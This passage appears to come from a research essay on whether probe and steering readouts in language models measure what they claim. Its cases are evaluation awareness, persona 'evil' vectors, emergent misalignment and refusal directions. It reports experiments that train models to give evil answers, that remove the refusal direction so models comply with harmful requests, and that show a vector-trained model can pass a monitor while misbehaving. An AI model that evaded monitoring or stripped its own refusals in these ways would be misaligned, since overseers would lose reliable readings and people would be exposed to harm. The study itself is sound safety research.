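|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent in the middle of a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who chose the agent framing would conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested, while one who chose the private chat would conclude the opposite. Of the 36 combinations, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Two published studies, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) and Manek (2026), had reached opposite conclusions, and both of their correlations fall within the range Noël found.

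Because the signs could be random with only four models, Noël split the 400 prompts into halves and computed each combination's trend on each half. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after a standard correction for using half the data, so a given framing produces much the same trend on new prompts. Both signs also appeared in two other model families, though most combinations gave a positive correlation (67% in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo-2).

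The directions also depended on the framing. Two directions built from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while two built from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. This pattern held for ten models from four families. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the method is highly reliable, because the same framings give almost the same direction, but it has poor convergent validity, because framings that should measure the same thing give different directions.

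### Why more test prompts barely help

Noël used generalizability theory (Cronbach et al., 1972) to find out where the variation in the scores came from. The theory treats each choice in a measurement, such as the framing or the test prompts, as a sample from many possible choices, and estimates how much of the variation each one causes. Consistent differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in their scores.

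The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance relevant to ranking models that reflects real differences between them. For k framings and n blocks of test prompts, it is

Eρ²(k, n) = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mf/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_r/(kn))

The term σ²_m is the variance between models. σ²_mf is large when the ranking of models changes with the framing, σ²_mi is large when it changes with the test prompts, and σ²_r is the remaining variance. The formula has no term for a framing that raises every model's score equally, because that doesn't change the ranking. Researchers conventionally want a coefficient of at least 0.80. With one framing and one sample of prompts, Noël's estimate was 0.018.

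Rounded numbers show why adding prompts is no cure. Set σ²_m to 1. Noël's estimates then put σ²_mf at about 46 and σ²_mi at about 3.4, roughly a thirteenth as large. With an unlimited number of test prompts, the last two terms vanish but the 46 stays:

1 / (1 + 46) ≈ 0.021

With an unlimited number of framings, the 46 vanishes. If the number of test prompts stays at the four blocks in Noël's design, the result is

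1 / (1 + 3.4/4) ≈ 0.54

More prompts would raise the coefficient from 0.018 to at most 0.021, while more framings could raise it to 0.541, Noël's exact limit. That is still below 0.80, so a good comparison of these four models would need more prompts and more framings. If models really differ as much as the published scores suggest, about nine framings would be enough. Noël got a similar figure, ten, from the measured differences between OLMo-2 models.

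These estimates have wide margins of error. The main ones come from four small models in one family, and the coefficient for a single framing ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three families. The OLMo-2 models differed more consistently, and differences between them accounted for 13.1% of the variance. Noël wrote the 36 combinations deliberately, so they aren't a random sample of what researchers would write, and a more uniform set would have produced less disagreement. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for much larger ones. Noël claims only that a score from one framing can't support a comparison between models, not that models fail to represent being tested.

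### What else a readout picks up

Among the 400 test prompts, those labelled as tests were artificial multiple-choice questions, while the others were requests from real users. A classifier that only counted words could separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choice" and "would" for one group and "write" and "message" for the other. To check how well a meaningless direction could score because of such differences, Noël randomly swapped the labels within the prompt pairs used to build Manek's directions. Directions built from these scrambled pairs reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

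Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the score that simple features of the input achieve alone, and the ceiling is the score that the whole input could support:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, earlier researchers had reported that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and social class from Llama-2-Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg found that a baseline that only counted short sequences of words and letters in the same conversations reached 92% to 98%, so the probes' scores are weak evidence of what the model represents. A probe for whether a statement is true beat its baseline by much more. Researchers had trained it on comparisons of numbers, and it was 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations. The baseline, trained and tested the same way, was 49% accurate.

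A floor guards against information that is easy to find in the text. It doesn't reveal whether a readout mixes its target with some other property. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, studied this using what statisticians call a nuisance, a property that differs from the target but may go along with it. Suppose that the target T is whether a restaurant review praises the service, the nuisance N is whether it praises the food, and each is 1 or 0. Compare two scores:

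s₁ = T

s₂ = T + 0.5·N

Reviews that praise the service get at least 1 on s₂, and all others get at most 0.5. Both scores separate the reviews perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, so no accuracy test on T can distinguish them. However, rewriting only the food remarks changes s₂ but not s₁.

Klein looked for this in two real models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each of four pairs of target and nuisance, Klein built 70 ordinary linear readouts from each model, using three methods and seven layers. In the training texts, the nuisance agreed with the target 90% of the time. Klein then edited test texts to change only the nuisance. People had written the edits for the restaurant reviews, and a language model wrote the rest. Klein kept an edit only if two language models agreed that the target had stayed the same. As placebos, Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms, which moved the scores by a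 median of only 1% to 6% of the gap between the two target classes.

The table gives the average shift after the real edits, again as a share of that gap. It covers only readouts whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best.

| Target | Nuisance | Shift in Qwen2.5-7B | Shift in Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 54–83% | 25–63% |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 9–42% | 11–33% |
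| Negative product review | Negation ("not", "never") | 3–12% | 2–11% |
| Negative product review | First person ("I", "my") | 11–22% | 6–25% |

In three of the four settings, equally accurate readouts differed several-fold in how much the nuisance changed their scores. For some readouts, changing the opinion of the food moved the "service" score most of the way to the opposite class. Accuracy did not consistently predict this sensitivity, since the more accurate readouts were less sensitive to the nuisance in some settings and more sensitive in others. The most accurate readouts for service all responded strongly when Klein changed the opinion of the service, so they all passed the convergent test, and only the discriminant test distinguished them.

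The two rows on product reviews show that the shift comes from correlations in the training texts. In ordinary reviews, negation is associated with negative opinions and the first person is not. In Klein's training texts, both appeared with negative opinions equally often, and the readouts picked up the first person at least as much as negation. When Klein trained on texts in which the nuisance and the target were unrelated, most of the systematic shift disappeared, although some remained for food and service. Removing the nuisance's direction before fitting the probe, and choosing among readouts by how well they performed when target and nuisance disagreed, reduced the shift in every setting and lowered accuracy very little.

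The problem Klein found may also affect persona vectors. The contrasting prompts that elicit evil and harmless answers also tend to change how rude, dramatic or long the answers are. These features can accompany the trait in nearly all the texts that define the vector, a closer association than in Klein's training sets. Rephrasing the texts, as Zhang, Wang and Su did for personality features, partly tests whether the vector picks up these other features. Edits that change only the rudeness of an answer would test this more directly.

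Klein studied only linear readouts in two models of moderate size, and language models rather than people checked most of the edits. Two other language models flagged 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits they sampled as faulty. Each test also covers only the nuisance factor that the researcher thought to name, so a readout that passes the test for mentions of food could still fail a test for review length.

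### A readout that reverses within one conversation

The truth probe that did well in Garg's comparison raises a further problem. A direction can work across topics and languages and still fail when the conversation changes. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, yes/no questions with each of the two possible answers. They fitted a probe to the activations at the answer token that predicted whether the answer was correct. To summarise a set of questions, they computed

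margin = sum over questions of [φ(correct answer) − φ(wrong answer)]

where φ is the probe's score. A negative margin means that, overall, the probe scores wrong answers as more factual than correct ones.

They first told the model it was "opposite day" and gave it examples of reversed answers. The model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the margin became negative. The probe may have learned only which answer the model was supposed to give, so they fitted a new probe to examples from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, where it had to pick out the true answer in either case.

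The new probe also reversed in longer conversations. Lampinen and colleagues replayed one conversation in which a model comes to claim consciousness, and another in which it describes the power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. After each conversation, the margin for questions on its topic was negative, while the margin for general facts hardly changed. The model's answers followed the same pattern. Accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras and from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about the model's consciousness, but remained at 95% on general facts. The researchers counted denying conscious experience as correct, which is more debatable than the chakra answers.

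Whether the property changed or only its encoding did depends partly on what the property is. If the probe is supposed to measure whether a statement is true, it failed, because the conversation didn't change the facts about chakras. But the reversal may be a correct reading of what the model currently treats as true. The model's answers changed along with the reading, and the probe still worked for general facts, so the direction had not simply reversed. The readings switched back and forth with the speaker in a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. They changed much less after science-fiction stories that the model had been asked to write and had presented as fiction. Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role and its underlying knowledge hasn't changed.

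Their steering experiment suggests that the encoding can change too. Steering along a second direction, at the token just before the answer, made the model say "yes" more often when there was no earlier conversation, but less often after the chakra conversation. A change in what the model treats as true wouldn't by itself explain this reversal. After the consciousness conversation, though, steering still worked in the usual direction. The experiment also used a different direction at a different token, so it doesn't show what the first direction does.

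Researchers could separate the two possibilities by fitting a new probe after several such conversations and testing it on others. If the probe could still pick out the true answers on the disputed topics, the model would have kept the information but encoded it differently. If no probe could do so on new conversations, that would suggest that what the model represents as true had changed. The evidence so far comes from a small set of conversations. Lampinen and colleagues found weaker reversals in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and little change in the 4-billion one. They could test only opposite day in Qwen3 14B, a model from another family.

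### Can averaging recover a single direction?

A defender of the direction view can accept all of Noël's measurements and reply that each framing gives a noisy estimate of one true direction. Averaging over many framings should then cancel what is peculiar to each and leave what they share, which would be evaluation awareness.

There is a common part. Noël found that 27.3% of the variance in the directions was common to all framings, while 39.9% was specific to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the framing for ordinary use. On these figures, two directions with no framing in common should have a cosine of about 0.27. Directions that share an evaluation framing should have 0.273 + 0.399 = 0.67, and those that share a framing for ordinary use 0.273 + 0.315 = 0.59. Each of the 36 directions shares no framing with 25 of the others, its evaluation framing with five, and its ordinary-use framing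 with five. The average is then

(25 × 0.273 + 5 × 0.672 + 5 × 0.588) / 35 = 0.375

which matches the measured 0.3749. A cosine of 0.27 is far above chance in a space with so many dimensions, so even framings with no wording in common do point partly the same way.

The same figures show how much averaging would help. If a researcher averages over a evaluation framings and b ordinary-use framings, the specific parts shrink and the common part makes up roughly this share of what is left:

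27.3 / (27.3 + 39.9/a + 31.5/b)

The share is about 70% with six of each, as in Noël's design, and reaches 90% with about 24 of each. A direction from a single pair of framings, which researchers typically use, is therefore mostly not the common direction, but a direction from enough framings could be close to it.

However, averaging removes only what differs between framings and keeps whatever they all share, including features the researcher didn't intend to measure. Collecting more of Klein's reviews would likewise not have separated food from service. In each of the three examples above, the evaluation framing describes people watching the model, while the framing for ordinary use describes an exchange that nobody is grading or reviewing. The common direction might therefore represent being watched rather than being tested. To tell these apart, a researcher could add framings in which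 supervisors monitor real work and others in which nobody observes a test until it is over.

Averaging did not make the comparison between models reliable either. When Noël averaged each Qwen2.5 model's scores over all 36 combinations, the four averages lay within 0.023 of each other, while the published scores for the same models had spread over 0.102. The coefficient for the whole set was only 0.257, partly because the 36 combinations reuse the same twelve framings. Scoring a single averaged direction might work better than averaging the scores. Even then, a researcher would have to show that the direction predicts behaviour under framings not used to build it, and that it does not respond to supervision alone. Passing those tests would make the direction a better measure of evaluation awareness and give researchers a reason to trust it, but a definition would not need such tests.

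## Whether models with the same behaviour score have the same readout

If the projection on the "evil" vector measures how evil a model is, two equally evil models should have similar projections. Testing this requires models that learned the same behaviour in different ways. The two copies of Qwen that Grant and colleagues protected against learning to be evil are such a pair.

### Two defences against learning a trait

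Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed along with persona vectors, steers the model towards the trait during training only. Inoculation prompting instead uses a prompt that asks for the trait, also during training only. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced this method at about the same time, in papers that are both called *Inoculation Prompting*. The usual explanation for both defences is that the vector or the prompt already accounts for the evil in the answers, so the model has less of it to learn.

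Grant and colleagues used 4,681 conversations with evil answers, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written when prompted to. In one, a user wants to help someone become more open to other perspectives, and the answer recommends gaslighting and isolating the person. They trained three copies of Qwen on these conversations for three passes. The first copy had no defence. For the second, they added the evil vector, multiplied by a strength ε of 2, to every token's activation at layer 20. For the third, they put one of three prompts before the user's first message, with instructions such as "Prioritize cruelty in your answers."

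### Matching the models

The strength of the vector defence depends on ε, and that of the prompt defence on how many prompts the researcher alternates between (fewer prompts protect better). To choose comparable strengths, Grant and colleagues measured how much each defence interfered with learning something harmless. They rewrote all the evil answers in capital letters, so that a model trained on them would learn a bad trait and a harmless habit together. Without a defence, the model wrote 99.4% of its letters as capitals. With three prompts it wrote 54.8%, and the closest match among the vector strengths was ε = 2, with 50.8%.

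With these settings and the original data, the defences gave similar evil scores, although the researchers hadn't tuned them to do so. To compare the readouts, they removed the vector and the prompts, ran all the models on the same evil training texts, and averaged the projections on the evil vector.

| Model | Judged "evil" (0–100) | Projection relative to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.0 | 0 |
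| Trained without a defence | 91.7 | +5.7 |
| Trained with the prompts | 31.6 | +2.2 |
| Trained with the vector | 33.3 | −7.0 |

The first three rows fit the direction view well. Training without a defence raised the score by 91.7 points and the projection by 5.7, so a model about a third as evil as the undefended one should have a projection about 2 higher than the starting model's. The prompt-trained model's projection is 2.2 higher. But the vector-trained model has nearly the same score as the prompt-trained one, and its projection is lower than the starting model's. The projections of these two models differ by 9.2, which is 1.6 times the difference between the starting model and the undefended one.

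The starting model is an even bigger problem for the direction view. It scores 0.0 for evil, yet its projection is higher than that of the vector-trained model, whose answers score 50 or more 30% of the time. Any threshold low enough to class the vector-trained model as evil would class the starting model as evil too. The graded version of the view implies that training with the vector made the model less evil. That is hard to believe, because the model went from giving harmless answers to recommending psychological warfare.

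A defender of the direction view has two good replies. The first is that Grant and colleagues took the measurements while the models were reading a fixed set of texts. This keeps the wording the same for all four models, but the projection might still be high when the vector-trained model writes an evil answer of its own. Comparing the projections on its evil and harmless answers would test this.

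The other reply is that training with the vector tampers with the readout, much as holding ice against a thermometer makes it a poor guide to the room's temperature. That is a reasonable defence of the projection as a measure, since Grant and colleagues found that it tracked the scores when they compared models trained with different steering vectors. But if the reply is right, the projection can change without a matching change in evil, so the two can't be the same thing. So a company that used preventative steering and then monitored the model with the same vector could get a reassuringly low reading from a model that still gives many evil answers.

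### Pushing the training signal along the vector

The two defences also affect training differently. The training loss measures how badly the model predicts each next token. For every activation, researchers can compute the direction g in which a small change would reduce the loss fastest. Training pushes the activation further along the evil vector v when the dot product s = g·v is positive, and in the opposite direction when it is negative.

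Before any training, the average cosine between g and the evil vector was 0.0122 on the evil texts, so the texts push the model towards the vector. The prompts reduced this to 0.0023, and adding the vector reversed it to −0.0214. The reason for the reversal follows from calculus. Since the researchers add εv at every token, the loss L changes with ε at the rate

dL/dε = −(sum of g·v over all tokens)

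The loss is therefore lowest at the strength where the total push along v changes from positive to negative, at about ε = 0.75. ε = 2 is past this point, so training pushes the model in the opposite direction to v. The usual explanation of the defences fits the prompts, which lowered the loss on the evil texts from 3.70 to 3.36, but not the vector at ε = 2, which raised the loss to 3.97.

To find out whether the push along the vector matters, Grant and colleagues changed it directly. At every layer and token, they replaced g with one of three versions:

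- attenuating: g − sv − |s|v
- amplifying: g − sv + |s|v
- removed: g − sv

If s is 3, for example, the component along v becomes −3, 3 or 0, and the rest of g stays the same. They trained each model this way for one pass through the evil data. The table gives the judged evil scores.

| Defence | Signal unchanged | Forced to attenuate | Forced to amplify | Component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
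| None | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Vector | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Prompts | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |

Forcing the signal to weaken almost eliminated the trait, while doing the same along a random direction left the undefended score at 91.5. Forcing the signal to strengthen produced a score of 97.7 even when the training data were harmless. This is good evidence for a control claim, because pushing along this one vector can determine whether the model acquires the trait.

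But removing the component hardly changed the undefended score, because the rest of the training signal is enough to make the model evil. Removing it weakened the vector's protection without eliminating it, and made no difference to the prompts' protection. Grant and colleagues also found that less than 8% of the change the evil vector makes to g (in squared length) was along the vector itself.

However, the score of 89.6 doesn't show that a model can become evil without moving along the vector. The same weights affect many tokens, so weight updates that come from the rest of the training signal can still shift the projection. Measuring the trained model's projection would show whether it had become evil without a rise along the vector. If the projection had risen, most ways of becoming evil might depend on moving along the vector.

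Research on emergent misalignment, the spread of one narrow kind of bad behaviour into general malice, provides some evidence for a bottleneck in a related case. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers after prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or careful, and extracted a small group of directions that separated the two. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing them from the signal that updates the weights had no effect (26.6%, against 26.7% without it). However, removing them from the activations also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have interfered with learning more generally.

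The forced signals are also much cruder than ordinary training. Amplification cut the coherence of the undefended model's answers from 89.4 to 31.0. When Grant and colleagues forced attenuation for three passes instead of one, the average projection went from −22.8 to −859.8 and the model wrote gibberish. These results show what a strong forced signal can do, but they are weaker evidence about what normally makes a model evil.

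One of the gradient measurements helps show whether the vector in the earlier comparison still means the same thing in the vector-trained model. At the end of that model's training, with the vector removed, the cosine between g and the evil vector was 0.0308 on the evil texts, up from 0.0122 at the start. Moving further along the vector would therefore still help this model predict evil answers. The direction seems to have kept its connection with evil text, so it is harder to attribute the low reading to a change in the vector's meaning. Other directions may also have come to carry the trait.

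### How similar was the behaviour?

An average score of 33 can come from a model whose answers all score 33, or from one that gives a perfectly evil answer a third of the time and a harmless one otherwise. The vector-trained and prompt-trained models differ somewhat in this way. Based on their standard errors, individual scores have a standard deviation of about 28 points for the vector-trained model and 37 for the prompt-trained one. The prompt-trained model has a slightly lower average, but more of its answers score 50 or above (36% against 30%). It gives more answers near the extremes, while the vector-trained model gives more that are moderately bad, such as advice to settle conflicts in ways that "favor the majority group".

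The match also depends on when training stops. With the vector, the score rises early and then stays level, but with the prompts it climbs gradually. In runs of only one pass, the score was 23.6 with the vector and 1.2 with the prompts.

The behaviour score also depends on the situation. Grant and colleagues trained and tested the models with the system prompt "You are an LLM chatbot." When they switched to Qwen's default system prompt, the vector-trained model's score fell from 33.3 to 4.8 and the prompt-trained model's from 31.6 to 1.2, while the undefended model's fell by only 6.7 points. Both defended models are therefore less evil than their main scores suggest if evil is defined by behaviour across many situations.

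The defences differ most in models that are already evil. Grant and colleagues further trained a model with a score of 91.7 on the same evil data. Compared with further training without a defence, adding the vector lowered the final score by 61.0 points, while adding the three prompts lowered it by only 0.7. On a model that started at 34.3, a single fixed prompt lowered the score by 4.8 points on average, compared with 28.2 for the vector.

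These results show that the methods have different effects. They don't directly show that the two matched models behave differently, since the experiment started from other models. A further test would be to train both matched models on more evil data without a defence and see whether one relapses faster. Someone who holds the behavioural view would have to decide whether a tendency to relapse is part of being evil or only a fact about how the model learns.

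Closer matching would help, but it is never complete. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compares pairs of small networks that had different training histories but reached average accuracies of 98.6% and 98.5%. The networks in a pair still disagreed on 2.74% of examples. Each was wrong only about 1.5% of the time, so they must have made almost entirely different mistakes. A single model can also change while its score on a coarse measure stays about the same. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026), three language models refused only about 2–3% of harmful requests throughout fine-tuning, even though their internal representations and next-token probabilities changed.

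A critic can always answer that two models with different readouts don't behave in exactly the same way, but this isn't enough to explain the result for the evil vector. If the projection measured evil on one scale for all models, a gap of 9.2 should go with a bigger difference in behaviour than the one between the harmless starting model and the undefended model. The differences in the spread of scores and in the response to a new system prompt are much smaller than that.

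The comparison of projections covers only one trait in one 7-billion-parameter model. Grant and colleagues found another close match in Qwen2.5-14B, which scored 62.5 after training with the vector and 64.1 after training with ten prompts. At the start of training, the cosine between g and the evil vector was again negative with the vector (−0.0248) and slightly positive with the prompts (0.0022). A useful next step would be to check whether the projections of those two models also moved apart.

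### Evidence that misaligned models converge

Other researchers have found that models trained on different bad data represent misalignment in similar ways. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues (2025) computed a difference-of-means direction for misalignment separately in several misaligned models. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the cosines between these directions were mostly above 0.8. Soligo and colleagues also suppressed misalignment in one model using a direction from another.

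The similarity may extend to the parts of the network that produce the behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one moved the activations towards that copy's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. When the researchers replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the starting model's, misaligned answers became less common:

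| Training data | All heads as trained | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Copying their outputs from one model into another restored 59% to 119% of their original effect on how strongly the model preferred misaligned answers. The test used only nine prompts, and the medical model had written all the example answers that defined the directions, which could make the three copies look more alike than they are.

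This convergence is compatible with the results for the evil vector, because two models can share a direction and still have very different projections on it. Soligo and colleagues compared directions found separately in different models, whereas Grant and colleagues compared how far different models lie along one direction. All the models in the convergence studies also became misaligned through ordinary fine-tuning, without a defence. Chen and colleagues found that movement along a persona vector predicted trait scores well in that setting, and the undefended model of Grant and colleagues fits this pattern. The relation failed only when the vector itself was used in training.

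The convergence has limits even without a defence. Li and colleagues noticed that the medical, financial and sports datasets all consist of requests for advice, so they also computed misalignment directions for models trained on data in other formats, including insecure code, unpopular aesthetic tastes, and some of the same material rewritten as code.

| Starting model | Training data of the two models | Average cosine |
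|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice; financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice; insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice; insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice; aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice; medical advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice; aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

Ablating a direction from one model could have the opposite effect in another. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

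Li and colleagues did not match these models on behaviour. Changing the format of the data reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average, and a model that rarely misbehaves provides fewer bad answers from which to compute a direction. Some of the low cosines could therefore be due to noise. But noise probably doesn't explain the ablation result, because removing a meaningless direction should have very little effect.

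They also found that misaligned models give more evil answers to questions that resemble their training data. For four models trained on insecure code, the average rank correlation between a question's distance from the data and the evilness of the answer was −0.75. When the researchers prompted the original models to be evil, the correlation was only −0.08. A trained and a prompted model could thus have the same average score but misbehave on different questions.

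### Different features behind similar scores

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found both a shared signal and differences between models. They fine-tuned copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, with an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong version for each subject. All the sets of wrong answers caused similar amounts of misalignment, and the code caused less. They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find which features became more active after fine-tuning, and steered with the leading candidates to see which affected misalignment.

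One feature, which Wang and colleagues call "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. It became more active in every misaligned model, and its increase alone separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones. The researchers found it partly by looking for features that became more active in some of these same models, but the most relevant features were so consistent that one misaligned model was enough to find them.

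The other features varied with the training data. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm and satire, while training on subtly wrong advice tended to activate one for understatement. These models had similar overall misalignment scores despite their different internal states, but their behaviour differed when Wang and colleagues scored several kinds of misbehaviour separately. Those trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers, while those trained on subtly wrong advice were less likely to recommend crimes. A feature for sarcasm in fiction, which strongly affects how often a model gives absurd answers, was more active in the models trained on obviously wrong advice.

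The features and the kinds of misbehaviour don't match one to one. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, and no trained model's mix of misbehaviour matched the effect of any single feature. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, report that misalignment training also changed a variety of features in four open models. It strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened others linked to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers.

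A model can also recover a behaviour without undoing the internal change that removed it. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five models to suppress refusals and then fine-tuned them on ordinary data. The edit lost 69% of its effect on average, but fine-tuning reversed only 0.4% of the edit itself. A researcher who looked only at the edited weights would therefore expect a model that hardly refuses, even though its refusal rate is now much closer to the original model's.

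Wang and colleagues' results suggest that researchers who find different readouts in models with equal scores should first try measuring behaviour in more detail. Doing so revealed differences between Wang and colleagues' models that the single score did not show, and the features partly predicted those differences. For the vector-trained and prompt-trained models, scoring separate kinds of evil answer in the same way might reveal more differences, but researchers would still need to explain why a model that gives evil answers has a lower projection than one that gives none.

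## Whether all refusals share one internal direction

Like "evil", refusal can cover several behaviours. A model may decline to plan a burglary because burglary is harmful, to transcribe a recording because it can't process audio, or to "fix it" because the user hasn't said what "it" is. A judge that only records whether the model helped gives all three answers the same score. If a single internal direction underlies all three, there is some reason to treat them as one property, but if each has its own, the score may combine several.

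### One direction for refusing harmful requests

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones, at several layers and token positions. They kept the resulting direction that changed refusals most while changing other behaviour least. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but far fewer when the researchers removed this direction from the activations. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

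This is strong evidence that the direction can control refusal, but it doesn't establish what the direction represents. The models refused the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones, so the difference between the two averages could reflect harm, refusal or both. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might stand for "harm" or "danger", and they describe the paper as an existence proof. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Every request the models were supposed to refuse was harmful, so the experiment couldn't show whether other refusals depend on the same direction.

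### Eleven kinds of refusal

To find out, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, collected 11 sets of requests that a model should decline. Most concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes, and professional advice that a model isn't qualified to give. Four others don't involve harm:

- "humanizing" requests, which treat the model as a person with a body or a life;
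- unsupported requests, such as transcribing audio;
- incomplete requests, which leave out something the model needs;
- indeterminate requests, which have no definite answer.

They computed a difference-of-means direction for each set in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and they ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Noise doesn't explain the differences, because directions computed from different samples of the same kind of request had average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99. (Some kinds had only 50 requests, so samples of 32 must have overlapped, which makes those figures somewhat too high.)

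A cosine of 0.5 between two directions could result from how the researchers built them, even if the two kinds of refused request have nothing in common. For ten of the 11 kinds, they subtracted the average for harmless requests drawn from the same pool. Suppose the averages for harmless, hateful and incomplete requests are equally far apart, forming an equilateral triangle. The two directions that start from the harmless corner are then 60° apart, which gives a cosine of 0.5. The cosines among the safety kinds, 0.51 to 0.92, were mostly well above this level, but the general safety direction had cosines of only 0.13 to 0.31 with the four kinds that don't involve harm.

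Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, avoid the problem by comparing each kind of refusal with its own set of answerable requests. They wrote 213 sets of four requests on the same topic and in the same format. One request asks about something that doesn't exist, so the model should say it doesn't know, and another asks about something real but sensitive. The other two are slightly edited versions of these that the model should answer. The ignorance and safety directions are therefore computed from separate requests, yet at the layer where they agreed most, their cosine was 0.70 to 0.79 in all six models. This is better evidence of a common component than the cosines of Joad and colleagues, at least for these two kinds of refusal.

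The overlap is asymmetric, however. A probe trained to recognise safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on refusals due to ignorance, but a probe trained on ignorance refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where chance is 50%. The two kinds also diverged sharply in the last few layers, where the difference between their directions favoured words such as "presently" for ignorance and "illegal" and "privacy" for safety. Son and colleagues suggest that a model first selects refusal and then specifies the reason.

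### Adding a direction and taking it away

Different directions can have the same effect on behaviour. Joad and colleagues steered the models along each of their 11 directions and tested them on 100 requests they should refuse and 100 they should answer. They chose the requests so that, without steering, the model refused half of each group. The WildGuard classifier judged whether each answer was a refusal. At the highest strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions give nearly the same trade-off between proper and excessive refusal, and so act as one control knob.

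The effects of different directions can't differ much once the model refuses almost everything. At a steering strength of 60 instead of 100, every direction still led Gemma to refuse at least 94% of the requests it should refuse, but the share of harmless requests it refused ranged from 47% to 100%. The directions that caused fewer refusals may need more strength. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen-7B-Chat, which left both refusal rates at about 50%, the same as without steering.

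Ablation revealed larger differences. When Joad and colleagues removed a direction derived from safety refusals, Gemma stopped refusing most harmful requests but continued to refuse many of the others:

| Kind of request | Harmless requests refused when steered at strength 60 | Still refused without the safety direction | Most common reason given when steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanizing | 66% | 45% | Inability (100%) |
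| Unsupported | 69% | 45% | Inability (100%) |
| Indeterminate | 71% | 45% | Inability (92%) |
| Incomplete | 47% | 34% | Unclear request (76%) |
| Help with crimes | 100% | 0% | Safety or ethics (88%) |
| Hate speech | 100% | 0% | Safety or ethics (72%) |
| Inappropriate topics | 99% | 0% | Safety or ethics (100%) |
| Unqualified advice | 100% | 6% | Safety or ethics (100%) |

The remaining refusals suggest that the model has other ways of refusing. But removing the safety direction also stopped more than half of the refusals in each of the first four rows, which would be surprising if their mechanisms were entirely separate. The other two models still refused 11% to 49% of requests of these four kinds. Those figures are harder to interpret because the researchers selected requests that Gemma refused, and the other models may not have refused all of them even before the direction was removed.

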